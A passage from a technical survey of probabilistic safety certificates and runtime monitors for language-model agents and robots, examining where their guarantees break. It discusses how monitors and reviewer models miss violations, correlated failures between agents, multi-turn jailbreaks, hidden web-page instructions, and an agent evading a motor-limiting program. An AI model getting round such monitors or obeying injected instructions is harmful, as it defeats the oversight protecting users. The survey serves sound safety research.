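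The slack rule can use the same model to bound the chance that drift reaches a given level at any time in a fixed number of turns, which the theorem in the two papers doesn't do. One choice is V = exp(40(D − 0.25)²), where D is drift. If drift starts at its average of 0.25, V starts at 1, and it is at least 602 when drift is 0.65 or higher. Its expected value rises by at most 0.22 per turn, or 22 over 100 turns. The chance that drift reaches 0.65 at any time in 100 turns is therefore at most (1 + 22)/602, or about 3.8%.

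Even this bound would apply to the model, not the agent. The process can rise above 1 or fall below 0, while the real score can't. The papers' design rule therefore guarantees very little, because a recovery rate above the drift rate only keeps average drift below 1, which the real score can never exceed anyway. The model's drift also moves continuously, so it must pass through 0.3 and 0.4 on its way to 0.65. A real agent can go from behaving perfectly to deleting a database in one tool call, for example after reading a malicious web page.

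A low drift score doesn't mean the agent is in an acceptable state. Suppose a contract has ten equally weighted rules, and the agent breaks only the one against sending customer data outside the company. Breaking one rule in ten adds 0.06 to the drift score. If its mix of actions otherwise looks normal, the agent could leak data at every turn and still score far below 0.27.

The contracts framework defines a property closer to probabilistic invariance. An agent satisfies a contract only if, with at least a stated probability, it obeys all the hard rules at every turn of a session. But the drift theorem does not establish that probability, so an operator has to estimate it from recorded sessions.

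### Barriers inside the language model

The next approach puts the boundary in the model's activations. As a language model produces each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that learns a function b of the hidden state that should be positive for safe text and negative for unsafe text. If b would be negative for the model's next hidden state, BarrierSteer changes that state before the model continues.

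To learn b, the program needs hidden states labeled safe or unsafe. People or other programs label each response as a whole, and every token in it gets the same label. A polite first sentence is therefore labeled unsafe if the reply later explains how to make a weapon, even if the same sentence also opens many harmless replies.

Suppose the hidden state has just moved from h′ to h, where b is negative. The program looks for the step u closest to the model's own step h − h′ that satisfies

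∇b(h)·u + a × b(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest and a sets the strength of the correction. The new hidden state is h′ + u. For one or two such conditions there is a formula for u, so the program doesn't have to search for it. With more conditions, it first merges them into one. Tran and colleagues tested the method on four families of models against ten kinds of attack. They report that it substantially reduced successful attacks while preserving performance on general knowledge and mathematics tests. Steering was 58 to 79 times faster than with the closest earlier method.

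The condition comes from control theory, where it keeps a system inside a set if the system moves continuously and the controller applies the condition at every moment. A language model's hidden state changes in jumps. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and is safe between −1 and 1, so that b(h) = 1 − h². The model is about to jump from 0.5 to 2. With a = 1, the rule moves it to −0.25 instead, which is safe. With a = 3, the rule moves it to −1.75, which is below the safe range. Both corrections satisfy the condition, because it uses only the slope of b at one point. Tran and colleagues assume that this local approximation is accurate over a single step.

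Even if every hidden state stayed on the right side of the boundary, the text could still be harmful. A hidden state in a middle layer doesn't determine the next word, because later layers also use information stored from earlier tokens and the decoder then picks a token at random. The function b is also a classifier trained on examples, and an attacker can look for harmful requests unlike any of them. Steering creates hidden states that the model would not otherwise have produced, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't establish its accuracy on these. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

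Suppose that among responses whose hidden states all pass the test, one in 1,000 is harmful. Even perfect steering would then leave a 0.1% risk per response. If that risk stays the same, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 is 63%. A proof about the text, rather than the hidden states, would need an upper limit on this miss rate that holds for every prompt an attacker could write. An agent may also cause harm by acting on text that looks harmless, as with the earlier command to delete a directory that colleagues had started to share.

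### Failure defined in the world

The guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, IASEAI 2026) avoids part of this problem by defining failure in terms of outcomes. For a shopping agent, failure might be a bank balance below a set limit, and for a driving agent, a collision. A *margin* measures the distance from failure, for example £100 above the limit, and becomes negative after a failure.

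The method uses reachability analysis to find the states from which the agent can still avoid failure. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin from failure that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe. The agent can avoid failure forever if this value is at least zero, but failure is unavoidable if it is negative. The guardrail checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would lead to a negative value with a safer one. It replaces these actions instead of only blocking them because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when a car is heading for an obstacle.

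Nobody can compute the safety value exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate it by reinforcement learning. They tested it in simulations of a car steering between obstacles, a shopping agent with a budget, and an assistant that advises a human driver. They report that it predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The obstacle simulation has only three variables (the car's position and heading), so they could compare their guardrail with the best possible behaviour there.

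In a world without chance, the exact safety value would give a strong guarantee, but the trained guardrail relies on several approximations of it. The agent's internal representation contains only what it has observed. For example, the same shopping page may appear whether or not a rent payment is about to leave the account. A sound safety value would have to be computed for the worst world that fits the agent's observations. Pandya and colleagues mention this stricter version, but for simplicity they treat each internal state as if it matched one state of the world.

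Random outcomes cause another problem. The equation for the value averages over possible next states, so good outcomes can cancel bad ones, as they did for the invalid certificate V(x) = x. If an order has a 0.9 probability of leading to a state valued at +£100 and a 0.1 probability of leading to one valued at −£100, where overspending is unavoidable, the average is +£80. The guardrail therefore permits the order despite its 10% chance of failure.

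Training also requires a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the account is £100 above its limit, and an order that the agent can no longer cancel will take it to £100 below the limit in 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target value in training is about +£27, and it becomes negative only when fewer than about 70 steps remain. A factor closer to 1 would detect the failure earlier. The trained model will also make errors, with no proven bound on them.

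### Certified conversations

Certificates for conversations use a less detailed model of the state but account for an attacker. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* assumes that each turn has probability at least q of keeping the conversation safe and preserving part of its safety margin. All k turns are then safe with probability at least q^k. The usefulness of this bound depends on how q is obtained.

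In this model, the state of a conversation is a list of numbers that a small, separate language model computes from the dialogue so far. The researchers sorted 500 harmless conversations into four clusters of similar states. A second theorem assigns a separate probability of a safe turn to each cluster and to each move between clusters. Suppose a turn is safe with probability at least 0.98 if it stays within a cluster and at least 0.7 if it moves between clusters. Twenty turns with three moves are then all safe with probability at least 0.98^17 × 0.7³, or 24%. Using 0.7 for every turn would give a bound of 0.7^20, or 0.08%. The bound also falls to 0.08% if an attacker can force a move at every turn.

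The experiments used six models from 2023 and 2024. In one attack, the conversation began innocently and came closer to a harmful request with each turn.

| Model | Turns | Certified chance of staying safe | Measured under gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |

The measured rates were higher than the certified ones in every test. But the certificate doesn't cover this attack. It covers only an attacker who changes up to five characters of a fixed reference message, for example by writing "lok" instead of "lock". A real attacker can rewrite the whole message.

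Even for small edits, the published numbers are not proven bounds. The theorem requires q to hold in every safe state, but the researchers estimated it as an average over 100 sampled turns per cluster. If a turn is safe with probability 99% in 99 out of 100 states and never safe in the other, the average is 98%, but the correct q is zero. An attacker would steer the conversation towards that state. The safety test is also weak because, by default, it counts any reply containing a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" as safe. A reply such as "I cannot recommend this, but here is how" would pass.

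The paper also makes two errors in its comparisons. First, it presents q^k as an improvement on p^k, where p is the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe. But q requires the turn to be safe and also to preserve some of the margin, so the true q can't exceed p, even though the estimates for Llama 2 are 0.79 for q and 0.78 for p. Second, the certified figures in the table come from a formula that, with the same inputs, multiplies the bound from the clusters alone by q once for each move between clusters, so it can't give a higher number than that bound. For Llama 2 over five turns, however, the paper lists 36% for the combined formula and 34% for the clusters alone.

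### What would make an abstraction sound

A small model supports a guarantee about the real agent if somebody proves a limit on the difference between them. Suppose each abstract state contains only acceptable or only unacceptable real states. Suppose also that, from every acceptable real state, the true probability of moving into any given group of abstract states is within ε of the model's figure. The earlier rule for errors in the kernel then applies. Scale a certificate V for the small model so that it is 1 on the unacceptable states. If the agent starts in abstract state s, then

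P(exit within T steps) ≤ V(s) + εT.

The limit ε has to hold for every real state that an abstract state covers, not just on average. In the stove example, the learned chain gives a robot away from the kitchen a chance of 5/240, or about 2%, of breaking the rule in the next minute. For a robot that has been away for 9 minutes, the true chance is 100%. So ε is at least about 98%, and the bound is vacuous after one step, even though the chain is exactly right on average.

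Engineers can often prove such a limit for physical systems. The abstractions Laurenti and Lahijanian describe divide the state space into cells and use the equations of motion to bound each transition probability over a whole cell. A language agent on the open internet has no such equations.

None of the approaches above gives such a limit. ProbGuard's theorem comes closest, but its ε compares two chains with the same abstract states. The drift theorem starts by assuming its random process. The guarantees for BarrierSteer depend on a learned classifier being right. Those for the IASEAI guardrail depend on an exact safety value, which training only approximates. Those for conversations depend on a worst-case probability, which the experiments only sampled.

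More data can make this gap harder to notice. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this in their second paper for systems with several components. In their example, each of three components succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to these figures puts the chance that all three succeed at 39.2%, but another distribution with the same figures gives 33.0%. If the second distribution is the true one, a lower confidence limit computed from the fitted model approaches 39.2% as the data accumulate, so the probability that the limit is at or below the true 33.0% falls to zero. In the same way, recording more runs of the household robot would narrow the confidence interval around 5%, even for a robot that has been away from the stove for 9 minutes.

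## What can be guaranteed from samples and monitoring alone?

A tester who can't model an agent's surroundings can still run the agent many times and count the violations, without defining a state, transition kernel or certificate. If each run lasts a whole session, the count covers every step, so the tester doesn't have to extend a one-step condition to later steps. But the result holds only with a stated confidence and only for sessions like the tested ones.

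### Counting clean runs

Suppose a tester makes n independent runs, each with the same unknown probability p of a violation, and sees x violations. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains the values of p under which such a count would not be surprising. Its upper end p̄ solves

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × p̄^k × (1 − p̄)^(n−k) = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing x or fewer violations when the true rate is p̄. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 for an upper limit alone and 0.025 for each end of a two-sided interval. If there were no violations, the equation becomes (1 − p̄)^n = δ, so p̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n). For a 95% upper limit, this is close to 3/n, the figure used earlier for the drone's gusts.

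149 clean runs are enough to bound an agent's violation rate below 2%, the figure that the certificate gave for the docking robot. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. At an hour per run, a thousand copies of the agent running in parallel would need 125 days. One violation raises the requirement to 4.7 million runs, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

A safe agent can also fail such a test. An agent with a true violation rate of one in two million, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a violation.

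### Searching the tree of possible replies

Sampling uses only a language model's outputs, but anyone with the weights can compute the exact probability of each possible next token. Nazeri and colleagues use those probabilities to bound the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Their method uses no supermartingale, although two of the four authors, Sadegh Soudjani and Alessandro Abate, specialize in certificates and abstractions for noisy systems. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing formal verification techniques do not readily apply to language models because inputs and outputs are high-dimensional, text is generated one random token at a time, and the probabilities of harm may be tiny.

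The method searches a tree of possible replies. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Harm is irreversible by definition here, so once the classifier flags a partial reply, every continuation of it also counts as harmful. The program adds up the probabilities of the flagged nodes it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this sum, so it is a certain lower bound on the probability of harm, with no confidence level needed.

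To find harmful branches quickly, the program averages the model's activations on 64 harmful replies and on 64 harmless ones, and takes the difference between the averages as a direction. It then expands partial replies that are both fairly probable and well aligned with this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the only effect is that the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is lower than it could have been.

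In one experiment, each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens on Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Sampling produced no harmful reply, but the limit allowed only about a dozen samples, so in most settings the 95% interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from 0 to 0.264. The tree search proved lower bounds between about 10^−34 and 10^−14, depending on the temperature and on how many tokens the decoder kept, and found nothing at the lowest temperature. Together, the results showed only that the true probability lay somewhere between these tiny lower bounds and about a quarter.

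The lower bounds were more informative for a small Llama model, where they reached 6 in 10 million. This refutes a claim that the model produces harm less than once in ten million replies, which would be hard to do by sampling with any reasonable number of samples. The search also found an unlikely token that made the model give harmful answers whenever it appeared, a weakness developers can then train against.

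An upper bound from the same tree is much harder to get, because a reply that begins harmlessly can still end harmfully. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both a lower and an upper bound. Their program always works on the most probable unresolved reply. If that reply is unfinished, the program gets the model's next-token probabilities, and if it is complete, the program runs the classifier on it. The chance of harm is at least the total probability of the replies found harmful, and at most that total plus the probability of all unresolved replies. They prove that no other order can resolve every reply above a chosen probability with fewer calls to the model.

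Even if the program checks replies in the best order, it can leave much of the total probability unresolved. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and at each one the model picks the most likely token with probability 0.9 and a single alternative with probability 0.1. The most probable reply then has a probability of about 0.003%. The program would have to classify about 8.5 trillion replies to resolve half of the total probability. To prove that harm occurs less than once in a million replies, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability.

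The main results in *BEAVER* are certificates of risk rather than safety. On tests of leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text with five open models, the program certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did. Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled adversarial instructions to wrap around the requests. For every model and task, they certified with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the instructions in their test distribution made the model risky.

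Sampling avoids checking the trillions of replies because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the tree. Rare events still require many samples because nearly all samples contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number by sampling from an intentionally unsafe version of the model. It weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of harm around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. But the result is an estimate, not a bound. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

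### Betting against a claimed rate

A Clopper–Pearson limit is valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is one in a million, so it should fail the test. A tester who plans three million runs will pass it by luck 5% of the time. If the tester is willing to extend the test to 4.7 million runs after one violation, the chance of a false pass rises to 7.6%. Being willing to extend it again to 6.3 million after a second violation raises the chance to 9.4%. The same problem arises when an operator watches a dashboard and acts once the numbers look right, because the operator is deciding every day whether to keep collecting data.

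Ville's inequality solves this problem, because it limits the chance that a supermartingale *ever* reaches a high level. Here the supermartingale is not a score for the agent's state but the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against a claim about the agent. Let the claim be that the violation rate is at most r. The gambler starts with £1, and after each run

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − r)),

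where x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run, and the gambler chooses the size of the bet, λ, before the run. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is at most 1. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching £20 is good evidence that the claim is false. The operator can look after every run and stop at any time.

If r = 1% and the bet is chosen for a true rate of 5%, each violation multiplies the wealth by 5 and each clean run multiplies it by 0.96. In this example, violations occur in runs 10, 30 and 45.

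| After run | Violations so far | Gambler's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | £0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | £3.45 |
| 29 | 1 | £1.58 |
| 30 | 2 | £7.88 |
| 44 | 2 | £4.42 |
| 45 | 3 | £22.11 |

The alarm rings at run 45, after three violations. No stake could make it ring before the first violation, because clean runs only shrink the wealth. Ville's inequality limits how often the alarm rings when the claim is true, but it doesn't limit how much harm occurs before the alarm or guarantee that a false claim will set it off. If the true rate were 2%, double the claimed limit, this gambler's wealth would tend to shrink, and the alarm might never ring. The remedy is to split the starting pound among several gamblers with different bets. With ten equal shares, the combined wealth is always at least a tenth of what the best gambler would have had starting with the whole pound.

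To certify that the agent is safe, a gambler can instead bet against the claim that its violation rate is at least r. The boldest such bet multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − r) after each clean run and loses everything at the first violation. For r equal to one in a million, the wealth reaches £20 after about three million clean runs, exactly as many as the Clopper-Pearson bound requires. Betting lets the tester stop early or continue without invalidating the result, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean runs needed to rule out rare violations.

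The runs needn't be independent, but the claim the gambler bets against must hold after every possible history. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a system in which a single coin toss decides every run, so all the runs succeed or all fail. The average success rate is 50%, but a gambler betting against "at most 50%" can multiply the wealth by 1.5 at each success and has £25.63 after eight. The gambler therefore wrongly certifies a rate above 50% half the time instead of 5% of the time. The claim was true on average, but after the first success the chance of another is 100%. In 8,000 simulated streams where the claim did hold after every history, with a true success rate of exactly 80%, the gambler wrongly certified a higher rate in at most 4.71% of streams for each of six bet sizes.

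### What betting monitors have achieved

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses betting to decide which of a model's answers to release. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. The model keeps learning on the hospital's own data, so last month's test results may no longer apply.

The program runs 15 statistical tests, one for each of 15 confidence thresholds. Each test places simulated bets against the claim that answers meeting its threshold fail the check too often. When a test's winnings are large enough, the program certifies that threshold. The program releases no answers until it has certified a threshold, and then it releases those that meet the loosest certified one.

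In 480 streams replayed from eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. It also stayed within the limit in 100 streams from models that were still training, with at least half of the answers released. In 9 of 16 adversarial settings, the method released no answers, although the abstract claims that it released answers in every setting. The limit held in those nine settings only because there were no released answers that could fail.

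The theorem is a little weaker than these results. It allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as more answers are released, and it assumes that any drift in the failure rate stays within a known budget. Even without this excess, a 5% limit permits one failed answer in twenty. The method releases answers based on the model's confidence, not the result of the check, so it is most useful when results arrive after the release decision. A hospital that has the result before release can withhold every answer that fails.

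The second method monitors a single run in progress. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program intended to stop coding agents that would fail anyway. The program learns warning rules from finished runs, such as combinations of repeated failed actions and tool errors. During a new run, an imaginary gambler bets that the warnings will appear on more than a set share of the steps, and the program stops the agent if the gambler's wealth reaches £100.

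The monitor's rules were trained on 180 attempts by a small open model to fix software bugs and tested on another 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving about a third of the tokens. That may be worthwhile for someone paying by the token, but the monitor would be a poor safety device because 69 of the 98 failing runs continued to the end. The false-alarm rate of 3 in 22 is also uncertain, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 3% to 35%.

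Better betting mathematics often would not improve a monitor much. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two betting monitors with a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a fixed threshold set on labelled examples to limit false alarms. The simple rule caught about as many bad outputs as the betting monitors and caught them earlier. One betting monitor exceeded its false-alarm limit in some tests. This was possible because Ville's inequality guarantees the limit only when the odds are actually fair, and that monitor estimates its odds from data.

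The score mattered more than the choice of rule. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. When a general-purpose classifier scored conversations in which people tried to provoke the model, every monitor missed more than a fifth of the unsafe ones.

### The temptation to multiply

Testing an agent and its reviewer separately could take far fewer than three million runs, but only if the reviewer is no more likely to err on the sessions where the agent does. Suppose the agent attempts something forbidden in 1 session in 1,000, and the reviewer, a second model that checks its actions, misses 1 violation in 1,000. If the condition holds, multiplying the two rates gives one missed violation in a million sessions, and a few thousand tests of each part should be enough.

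Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this kind of independence in August 2026, in their second paper on behavioural contracts. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent did a retail or financial task and handed over to another, and fixed code, not a language model, scored both agents. In 6,000 of those missions, the two agents were copies of the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 missions in which at least one failed, both failed in 2,177, or 90%.

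The agents' failures may be associated partly because the second agent received flawed work from the first. But the association also appeared in two smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately on the same task. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association but did not remove it. With different models, both agents still failed in 74% to 79% of the handover missions where either failed. Using a model from another company, rather than a different one from the same company, made no consistent difference.

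These were small models that failed often, and the overlap may be different for rare failures. When the first agent was Grok 4.5, which failed in under 2% of missions, both agents failed in only 29% of the missions where either did. Joint failures were still 17 times as common as they would be if the agents failed independently. If an agent and its reviewer each failed once in 1,000 sessions and overlapped as much as the Mistral copies, they would fail together about once in 1,060 sessions. Multiplying their failure rates would give one in a million, which is too low by a factor of nearly 1,000.

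Dependence between agents' failures doesn't always make a system less reliable. When every agent in a chain has to succeed, failures that coincide affect fewer missions, so multiplying the agents' success rates underestimates the chain's success rate. But assuming independence overestimates the reliability of reviewers, votes and backups, which people add for safety.

### A floor that assumes nothing about how agents fail together

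Without an assumption about dependence, individual success rates may guarantee nothing about joint success. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, each could fail in a different quarter of the missions, and the four would never all succeed in the same mission. Measuring how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the possibilities. In the earlier example of three components, each succeeded in 60% of missions and each pair succeeded together in 46.5%. The missions where the first and second both succeed, and those where the first and third both succeed, all fall within the 60% where the first succeeds. These two sets must therefore overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all missions, and all three components succeed in that overlap.

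Bhardwaj and colleagues generalise this reasoning with a linear programme. Its unknowns are the probabilities of every pattern of success and failure among the agents (16 patterns for four agents). The programme finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed, given the measurements. Because the measurements come from a finite sample, the programme represents each one as a Clopper–Pearson interval, wide enough that all the intervals contain their true values simultaneously with 95% confidence.

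One test used 717 missions, each run with four copies of one model. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a floor of 0.2455, meaning that all four agents succeed in at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the success rates for groups of three, from the same missions, raised the floor to 0.4116. The number of possible patterns of success and failure doubles with each extra agent, so the calculation is infeasible for a system of fifty agents.

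All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of those missions, and a Clopper–Pearson limit on that count gives a lower bound of about 50%. Counting the outcomes of the whole system is simpler and gives a tighter bound. It also accounts for any dependence between the parts, because each mission counts once however its agents interact. The linear programme is for systems whose parts have been tested in smaller groups but never all together.

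Both calculations still assume that the missions are independent of one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this and found only slight correlations between successive missions. Assuming a stronger correlation than any they measured lowered the floors by at most 2.7 percentage points. But they ran all the missions in about four hours on one day, so the check can't reveal changes that take weeks.

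### When tomorrow's tasks are different

A safety guarantee based on counting violations in a sample assumes that future tasks will resemble the sampled ones. Suppose an agent commits a violation in 1 in 10 million ordinary sessions, but in 1 in 100 sessions in which a web page contains hidden instructions. A test without such pages would probably produce three million clean runs and a certified limit of one violation per million sessions. If 1 in 1,000 later sessions involves such a page, the true rate is about 10 per million. If attackers can put the instructions on every page the agent reads, the rate is 1 in 100. The linear programme's floor, the thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues calibrate, and the rules that Chen and colleagues learn all depend on the same assumption.

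The agent may also change while the tasks stay the same. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) point out that a company selling access to a model can quietly send requests to a cheaper one. In their example, the better model succeeds at 61% of tasks and the cheaper one at 50%, for less than a third of the cost. They propose tying the provider's payment to a running statistical test that stays valid no matter when the customer leaves.

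A betting monitor on the live system keeps its false-alarm rate even if the future doesn't resemble the past, but it can detect a change only after the change shows up in the results. If its bets were based on both success rates in that example, it would detect the switch after a little over 120 tasks on average. If a violation rate rose from one in a million to ten in a million, detecting the change with the best-suited bet would typically take a few hundred thousand runs, and at least two violations would have to occur first.

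## Can a certificate protect part of a system that contains a language agent?

Engineers can write down a transition kernel for a drone's autopilot or a robot's wheels, so they can certify that part of the system and let the language agent act only through it. Nobody can write down a transition kernel for a language agent on the open internet, but the proof doesn't need a model of the agent because it covers every command the agent could send.

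### Certifying every permitted command

Suppose a language agent steers the drone in its corridor. At each step the agent chooses a target offset from the centre line, and the drone reaches that target, give or take the usual Gaussian gust. A small program between the agent and the motors keeps every target within 39 centimetres of the centre.

With the score V = exp(15x²), the expected next score for a target m is 1.195 × exp(21.43m²), which is at most about 31 for permitted targets. The current score is always at least 1, so the expected rise per step is at most about 30. The slack rule then bounds the chance of touching a wall within 1,000 steps by (1 + 30,100)/3.27 million, or about 0.9%. The proof lets the agent choose any permitted target at every step, so the bound still holds if the agent is confused or an attacker has taken it over.

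Achieving this bound requires restricting movement. If the program allowed targets up to 60 centimetres from the centre, the same calculation would give a bound of 82%.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a more flexible arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody fully understands with a simple backup. A monitor checks only whether the backup could still recover the system after the next step or two, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. For the drone, a target of 60 centimetres would pass this check, because the chance of hitting a wall in the next 100 steps would be under 0.1% if the original controller took over straight afterwards. But an agent that chose this target at every step would never trigger the switch, and would have a 27% chance of hitting the wall within 10,000 steps. Being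 recoverable at each step doesn't limit the risk of the whole flight, so the monitor also needs a limit on the total risk.

This assumes that the agent has no other way to act. If it can log in to the motor controller directly or rewrite the program that limits its targets, the theorem doesn't apply. Such an assumption can easily fail, as it did with the simulations that turned out to have internet access.

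### A robot that asks a vision model where it may go

Unlike the drone's engineers, who know where the walls are, a robot in an unfamiliar hospital has to work out for itself which areas to avoid, including some that contain no obstacle, such as the floor around a warning sign. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give this task to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

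CORE gives a vision-language model images from a robot's camera. The model outputs rules built from four relations (on, near, around and between), such as a rule that the area around a wet floor sign is unsafe. A second program finds the sign in the image, and CORE uses a depth camera to place the unsafe area on a map of 20-centimetre squares. A filter then changes the planned motion as little as possible while limiting how fast the robot may approach an unsafe square. With the published settings, the limit is 0.5 metres per second when the square is two metres away and 0.1 metres per second when it is 40 centimetres away.

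The filter is an ordinary barrier method without probabilities. The supermartingale argument concerns the vision model and bounds the chance that the robot ever enters an undetected unsafe area. The score is c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe area and c and ℓ are positive constants. With both constants set to one metre, the score is 0.2 when the robot is four metres away and 1 when it enters the area.

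Each time the model looks and finds nothing, a nearby hazard becomes less likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an unsafe area just ahead, and the model detects such areas 85% of the time, roughly its success rate on 100 test images. The chance falls to 6% after one look that finds nothing, and to about 1% after two. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a model that overlooks a sign once will probably overlook it again a few seconds later. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore reserve a third of the permitted risk for settings where the model is unreliable, and assume a cautious detection rate elsewhere. They also assume that the robot's motion is known, that it starts at least four metres from any unsafe area, and that a map update never marks the robot's own position as unsafe. Under these assumptions, they report a certificate that at least 90% of journeys stay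 safe.

The proof has a gap. The theorem's condition keeps the average score below a limit at each moment, here about 0.067. Ville's inequality has a stronger requirement, that the score doesn't rise on average from any point the system may reach. According to a footnote, the score may rise when it is low, and the result rests instead on e-processes, a generalisation of supermartingales. But for an e-process, the average must stay within the limit under every rule for when to stop, including "stop on entering a hazard", and the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose the robot has an independent 6% chance of entering an undetected hazard in each new room, and no other hazards are near. The average score stays within the limit in every room, but the chance of entering a hazard somewhere in 20 rooms is 71%. The 90% figure therefore requires some limit on how much new ground the robot covers.

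The theorem also assumes that nearer hazards are easier to detect. But the robot discards measurements of anything closer than three metres, because close objects block its view, so it has little chance to correct a miss at short range.

CORE stopped the planner from steering the robot somewhere unsafe in 28 of the 30 simulated tasks where it tried to. A version with rules that a language model wrote in advance, without seeing the scene, prevented this in 5 tasks, and plain obstacle avoidance prevented it in none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 such tasks. Two failures in 30 are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 20%, so the tests are too small to confirm the certified rate of 10%.

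All the failures came from the vision model's rules or from placing those rules wrongly on the map, not from the filter. In one trial, the robot followed its rules perfectly, but the model had detected only a bin and a table and missed the wet floor sign.

### A car that takes instructions

In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) use a language model to set the requirement. A passenger describes the ride they want in ordinary words, and the model translates this into a limit on how far the car may stray from the lane's centre, an initial estimate of the road's grip, and settings for revising that estimate. The model runs at a slower pace than the steering, so it never delays the steering.

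The controller uses a model of the car with twelve state variables and one unknown, the friction of the road. At each step it estimates the probability Ψ that the car would stay in its lane for the next T steps under a standard driving policy. It then permits only actions that satisfy

E[next Ψ] ≥ Ψ − a(Ψ − 0.9),

where a is between 0 and 1 and 0.9 is the required probability. With a = 0.5, a car at 0.94 may choose an action that lowers the expected probability by 0.02. At 0.90 it may not lower it at all, and at 0.86 it has to raise it by 0.02. If the car starts above 0.9 and can always find a permitted action, the average of Ψ stays at or above 0.9 at every later step.

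This is weaker than probabilistic invariance, because the 90% applies to a window that moves forward with the car. A car that slides out of its lane and returns counts as safe again, as with a score that isn't frozen on exit, so its chance of leaving at some point can be far above 10%. The controller also computes Ψ from its current beliefs about friction, so the probability will be wrong if those beliefs are.

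In a simulated test of that weakness, the passenger insisted that an icy road was dry. Given this claim, three language models set the initial friction estimate between 0.82 and 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements during the drive brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs. On the next drive, the language model had access to the record of the first, and the car stayed safe in every run.

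The car can correct its estimate of friction by measuring it, but it can't correct the lane limit this way, because the limit is whatever the language model writes. If the model writes ten metres instead of one, the theorem still holds, and the car may drive into a field without violating the certificate.

### Adding up the layers

In both systems, safety depends on interpreting the situation correctly as well as on a sound controller. Bensalem and colleagues, whose example is a care robot that finds a clinical procedure under way in Room 15, propose three layers to address both. The user layer checks a plan against the instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. The operational layer checks whether the robot has been approved to work in that kind of surroundings. The functional layer controls the robot's motion and could include a barrier certificate. Each layer has a contract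 that states what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

Suppose each layer's figure is 0.95. The overall probability depends on what the figures mean.

| What the 0.95 means | Chance that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|
| Each layer's rate when the earlier layers have held | 0.95³ = 0.857 |
| Each layer's rate over all tasks, dependence unknown | At least 0.85, at most 0.95 |

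The lower figure of 0.85 applies if no two layers fail on the same task, so the three 5% failure rates add up to 15%. The upper figure applies if all three layers fail on exactly the same tasks.

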